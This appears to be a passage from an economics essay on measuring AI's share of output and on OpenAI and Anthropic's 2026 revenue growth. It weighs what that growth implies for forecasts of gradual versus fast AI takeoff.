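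This is about eight times the 0.1% calculated from the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate covers every company's computing, including free chatbots and AI that companies run for their own use. Korinek and McKelvey derived the $164 billion from computing costs, not observed revenue. They assumed, from anecdotal reports, that half of all AI computing goes to serving users, and multiplied the cost of that half by 1.5. OpenAI booked only $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, so either free and internal use is worth a great deal or the assumptions make the estimate too high.

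AI GDP grew by about 145% in dollars in 2025, and by about 2,660% after adjustment for quality. The difference comes mostly from the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance on standard tests, which falls by an estimated 94% a year. A dollar therefore buys 16 times as much as it did the year before. Spending on AI services also grew about 2.4-fold, so the estimated quantity grew about 39-fold.

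The adjustment assumes that a model's test performance is worth the same to its users however cheap it becomes. Suppose a company pays $1 for an answer in 2024 and 6 cents for an equally good one in 2025. If it now buys 16 answers, the adjustment counts 16 times the output, even if the other 15 are of little use. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that real US growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if every gain in quality had passed straight into final output. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that the error in today's GDP figures is large. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, estimates that counting free media and information, including AI, would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to growth from 2022 to 2025.

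The objection weakens the inference that AI is little used because its share of the economy is small. It is less damaging to Hanson's milestone, which is about who earns the income. If AI took over $10 billion worth of translation and charged $100 million for it, translators would lose $10 billion, but AI's income would rise by only $100 million. Customers could spend the other $9.9 billion on things that people still make. AI could do a great deal of work this way without earning anything close to what people earn. So far, though, falling prices have not kept AI's share down, because use has grown faster than prices have fallen.

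Korinek and McKelvey expect the pattern to change if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers in general. Customers would then compare its price with wages instead of with last year's model, and the price might stop falling so quickly. Growth in the quantity of AI would start to appear in income and GDP, "potentially abruptly", even if AI had improved steadily.

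## How each side read the revenue growth of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $130 billion by the end of October, or about 0.4% of US GDP and 0.12% of world output. People who expect AI to soon transform the economy see this growth as strong evidence for their view, while skeptics doubt that it helps much in predicting the next few decades. There is a separate dispute over whether the growth also points to a gradual takeoff.

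### The figures for 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the fall, before its shares began trading in November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the securities filing that the run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier.

OpenAI was still private, and reports of its revenue conflict. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That figure seems to have come from investors who were trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's own figure was approaching $50 billion, though the company told investors it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing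 debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figure was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

The spring figures below are Anthropic's own statements, which Willison (2026) collected, and the summer ones come from You and Bye.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
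| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | almost $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | | about $50 billion |

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription charges. The run rate at the end of October 2026 was $81 billion. Booked revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion, which is $68 billion over four quarters. The $13 billion difference is consistent with Anthropic's growth in the two months after mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).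 If the fourth quarter brings in a quarter of $81 billion, revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, a third below the run rate.

Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Its quarterly revenue growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, because he attributed much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. The October figure doesn't show a pickup yet, since a 14% monthly rise compounds to 48% a quarter, about the same pace as before.

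OpenAI's growth was even less steady. Its chief financial officer said the run rate had risen 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and then it stayed flat for two months. Since customers switch between the two companies, their combined run rate is a better guide to demand for AI. It rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, and to $105 billion about four months later. At those rates, it would grow about 11-fold and 7-fold in a year. From August to the end of October it rose to about $130 billion, a rate that would make it two to three times as large in a year.

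That last figure probably understates the growth. OpenAI's August number included revenue from Microsoft's cloud customers that it had stopped receiving around April, so the later numbers start from a lower base. The companies also record sales through cloud platforms differently, with Anthropic counting the full price and OpenAI counting only its own share.

### Epoch AI on progress and diffusion

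You and Bye published their reading in August 2026, before the slowdown was clear. They argue that a fast-growing technology company usually runs out of easy improvements and new customers, and its growth falls from perhaps threefold a year to twofold, then 50%, then the 20 to 30% of today's mature technology giants. Combined revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic had instead sped up in both 2025 and 2026, reaching an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. They take each year without a slowdown as some evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies.

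They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own) may have become good enough to be widely useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had set off a similar burst of growth, in which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The 2026 burst could fade in the same way, at least until AI can take on large projects or automate office work outside programming, and nobody knows how many more such thresholds there are.

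How long revenue growth can last depends largely on whether it comes from better models or from diffusion. Diffusion usually slows within a few years, as most of the people who want a product get it. Growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving, provided each new level of ability brings a new wave of adoption. You and Bye think both have mattered but don't try to measure how much.

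Anthropic's filing hints that revenue grew through diffusion, with more large customers each paying about as much as before, but the evidence is ambiguous. In the year to September, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew about 12.5-fold, from just over 950 to over 11,900, while quarterly revenue grew about 12.3-fold. The customer count would also include a company that spent $20,000 in 2025 and $200,000 in 2026 because the newer models could do more of its work.

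You and Bye's newsletter is best known for extrapolating the two companies' revenue. That revenue was roughly a thousandth of world output, so it would have to grow about a thousandfold to equal it. They calculated what would happen if revenue tripled each year, but lower growth rates give very different results.

| Growth each year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | about 6 |
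| 2 times | 10 |
| 1.3 times | about 26 |

You and Bye call the extrapolation very naive and say six years is "not really a reasonable forecast". They think it natural to expect growth to slow as companies get bigger, but leave open whether AI's will. They use the number to argue that either growth will slow within about six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. A slowdown would not be unusual, since growth has slowed in every earlier industry. If AI revenue followed the usual path, it might grow threefold next year, then twofold, then 50%, and then 25% a year. It would be nine times as large after three years, but the rest of the thousandfold rise would take another 21 years.

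The same arithmetic counts against Hanson's forecast of a century or more. For the rise to take 100 years, AI revenue would have to outgrow the world economy by an average of only about 7% a year. Mature technology giants have recently grown faster than that. A century is still possible if the boom ends in a long bust, or if AI mostly replaces other software without taking income from human workers. Otherwise, growth would have to slow very early, while AI revenue was still a tiny share of world income.

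You and Bye are more confident about a smaller claim. If model progress and revenue growth continue for another year and combined revenue passes $300 billion, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually even if the models stop improving in August 2027. A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of world output, so an industry that size would be enormous but would not transform the economy.

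### Schubert's argument and the replies

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argued in May that caution is no longer a reason to expect human-level AI to be far off. He thinks skeptics once had a point when they dismissed forecasts of it as speculation. A well-known 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, relied on a debatable comparison between the computation brains do and the computation needed to train AI. Benchmarks are more direct evidence. The research group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert, and Schubert reports that this length was doubling every three months. But METR's tasks are unusually well defined compared with the work in real jobs.

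Schubert thinks revenue needs less theory than either, since it records what people pay. He says plausible extrapolations of revenue are arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. Hype can easily inflate investment, but he finds it harder to believe that daily users are wrong about AI's value. Anyone who expects very long timelines must therefore expect revenue growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on them.

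Yarrow Bouchard, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that other explanations fit the revenue equally well. AI could be in an investment bubble, or it could be useful for a limited range of work without leading to human-level AI. Bouchard called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Extrapolating a few years of Tesla's fastest growth far enough would also make Tesla the whole world economy, and people don't expect that because they understand what will stop the growth.

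Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026, but extrapolating from that quarter would have overestimated its growth. If it had kept tripling every quarter, its run rate would have reached about $350 billion by the end of October, over four times the actual $81 billion. Expecting growth to return to its pace in earlier years would have led to an underestimate. The combined run rate was about $130 billion at the end of October, compared with about $77 billion if it had grown at its 2024 pace of about threefold a year, or about $109 billion at its 2025 pace.

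The objection about narrow usefulness seems stronger than the one about a bubble. Anthropic now has over 11,900 customers who each pay at least $100,000 a year. Customers can overspend while experimenting with a new tool, and usage charges can fall as fast as they rose, but that many large buyers are unlikely to be getting nothing for their money. The benefit could still come mainly from programming. Another commenter, Craig Green, pointed out that today's kind of AI could add a lot to economic growth even if technical problems kept it from ever matching people's general abilities.

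Josh You of Epoch AI defended the use of revenue in the same discussion. He noted that in data on fast-growing software companies, the growth rate typically falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, whereas Anthropic's growth rate had increased about tenfold at a far higher level of revenue. He found this "strongly suggestive" that transformative AI was imminent, though not proof. But he thought it had ruled out the possibility that language models would only be as big as smartphones or the internet, which brought the leading companies about $1 trillion a year. That conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic's run rate was $45 billion at the time, and Bouchard's question about what would keep the growth going applies to it. Josh You had also predicted that Anthropic's growth would slow within a few months, and it did.

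You and Bye, who follow AI companies' revenue growth closely, call its acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing". The record since 2023 is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume an early return to ordinary growth, but it covers less than four years, while Hanson's forecast covers a century.

### Why some economists still expect slow change

Few economists who expect slow change have argued about the 2026 revenue figures specifically. They rely more on models of how automation affects output.

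Jones and Tonetti, who estimated that about 2% of the remaining tasks become automated each year, emphasize what they call weak links. Most products require many tasks, and the ones people still do limit how much can be produced. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI learns to do five hours of the work instantly. A worker can then finish twice as many jobs, but no more than that, however much better AI gets at those tasks. In their model, growth accelerates for decades, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been.

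Weak links, the tasks AI can't do, could also limit its revenue. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job for almost nothing, most of the customer's money may go to the person who does the tenth. Rapid revenue growth from a very low level is compatible with such a limit, because AI is still taking on new tasks and the ones it can't do have not yet slowed its growth.

The argument depends on people continuing to do some tasks for a long time. If AI takes over five hours of a ten-hour job, the worker's output doubles. At nine hours, output is ten times the original, and at 9.9 hours it is a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so weak links make the change slower at first and more sudden later if AI eventually does those too.

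Economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert discusses did not expect explosive growth, even when told to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform the best humans at research, coding and leadership, and handle nearly all physical tasks. They projected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labor force, compared with about 61% now. Schubert suspects that many hadn't fully absorbed the scenario or thought much about AI and growth. Kevin Kuruc replied that the economists surveyed seem to have been chosen because they work on that subject. He added that 3.5% could be twice the growth rate without AI, since he would otherwise expect an aging population and scarcer new ideas to slow growth.

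As David Mathers noted in another reply, the survey provides little evidence about when AI will match human abilities, because respondents had to assume that this happens early. They forecast what would happen after that, and AI revenue of 0.4% of GDP is not yet evidence for or against their forecast.

### Whether revenue growth confirms a gradual takeoff

Christiano expected AI to earn a lot of money before it became overwhelmingly capable, and Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until then. Rapid revenue growth seems to fit Christiano's prediction, but it leaves the question wide open by his own test, which involves a four-year doubling of world output. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, or roughly $21 trillion of extra output in the first year alone. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion in the first ten months of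 2026, so AI revenue would have to grow by around 200 times as much to supply that output.

Faster revenue growth makes a transformation look closer, but it can also count against a gradual takeoff. Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If AI were a perfect substitute for human labor, a yearly tripling of its output would just pass this test, and a yearly quadrupling would fail it. The combined run rate more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. Growth that fast would fail the test if it somehow continued until AI dominated the economy, while the slower growth since August would pass.

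One could read 2026 as a win for Yudkowsky, because AI's abilities are so far ahead of its economic effects. He and Christiano had bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who lost, had thought it unlikely and said that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Models with that level of mathematical ability are now widely available, but they have affected economic output much less than many people would have expected.

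Christiano seems to have expected AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before any system could easily take over the world. That now looks too high, but more than $1 trillion seems likely and $10 trillion is possible. The case for Christiano is that such revenue would be closer to his expectation than to the lower revenue Yudkowsky's view implied, at least in powers of ten. But the $1 trillion is itself a forecast, and Yudkowsky never gave an upper limit for revenue.

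*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, shows how well rapid revenue growth fits a fast takeoff. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within about a year, before the wider economy has changed much. AI companies still roughly triple their revenue each year. There was little evidence for that growth rate at the time, mainly OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and the forecast behind the scenario expected growth to slow gradually. The scenario's fictional leading company reaches $100 billion of annualized revenue by mid-2027. Anthropic was at $81 billion eight months before then, so revenue is roughly on the scenario's schedule or ahead of it.

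Annual revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. In both Christiano's view and *AI 2027*, AI revenue passes that level while growing several-fold a year, so we can't use the growth of 2026 to decide between them.
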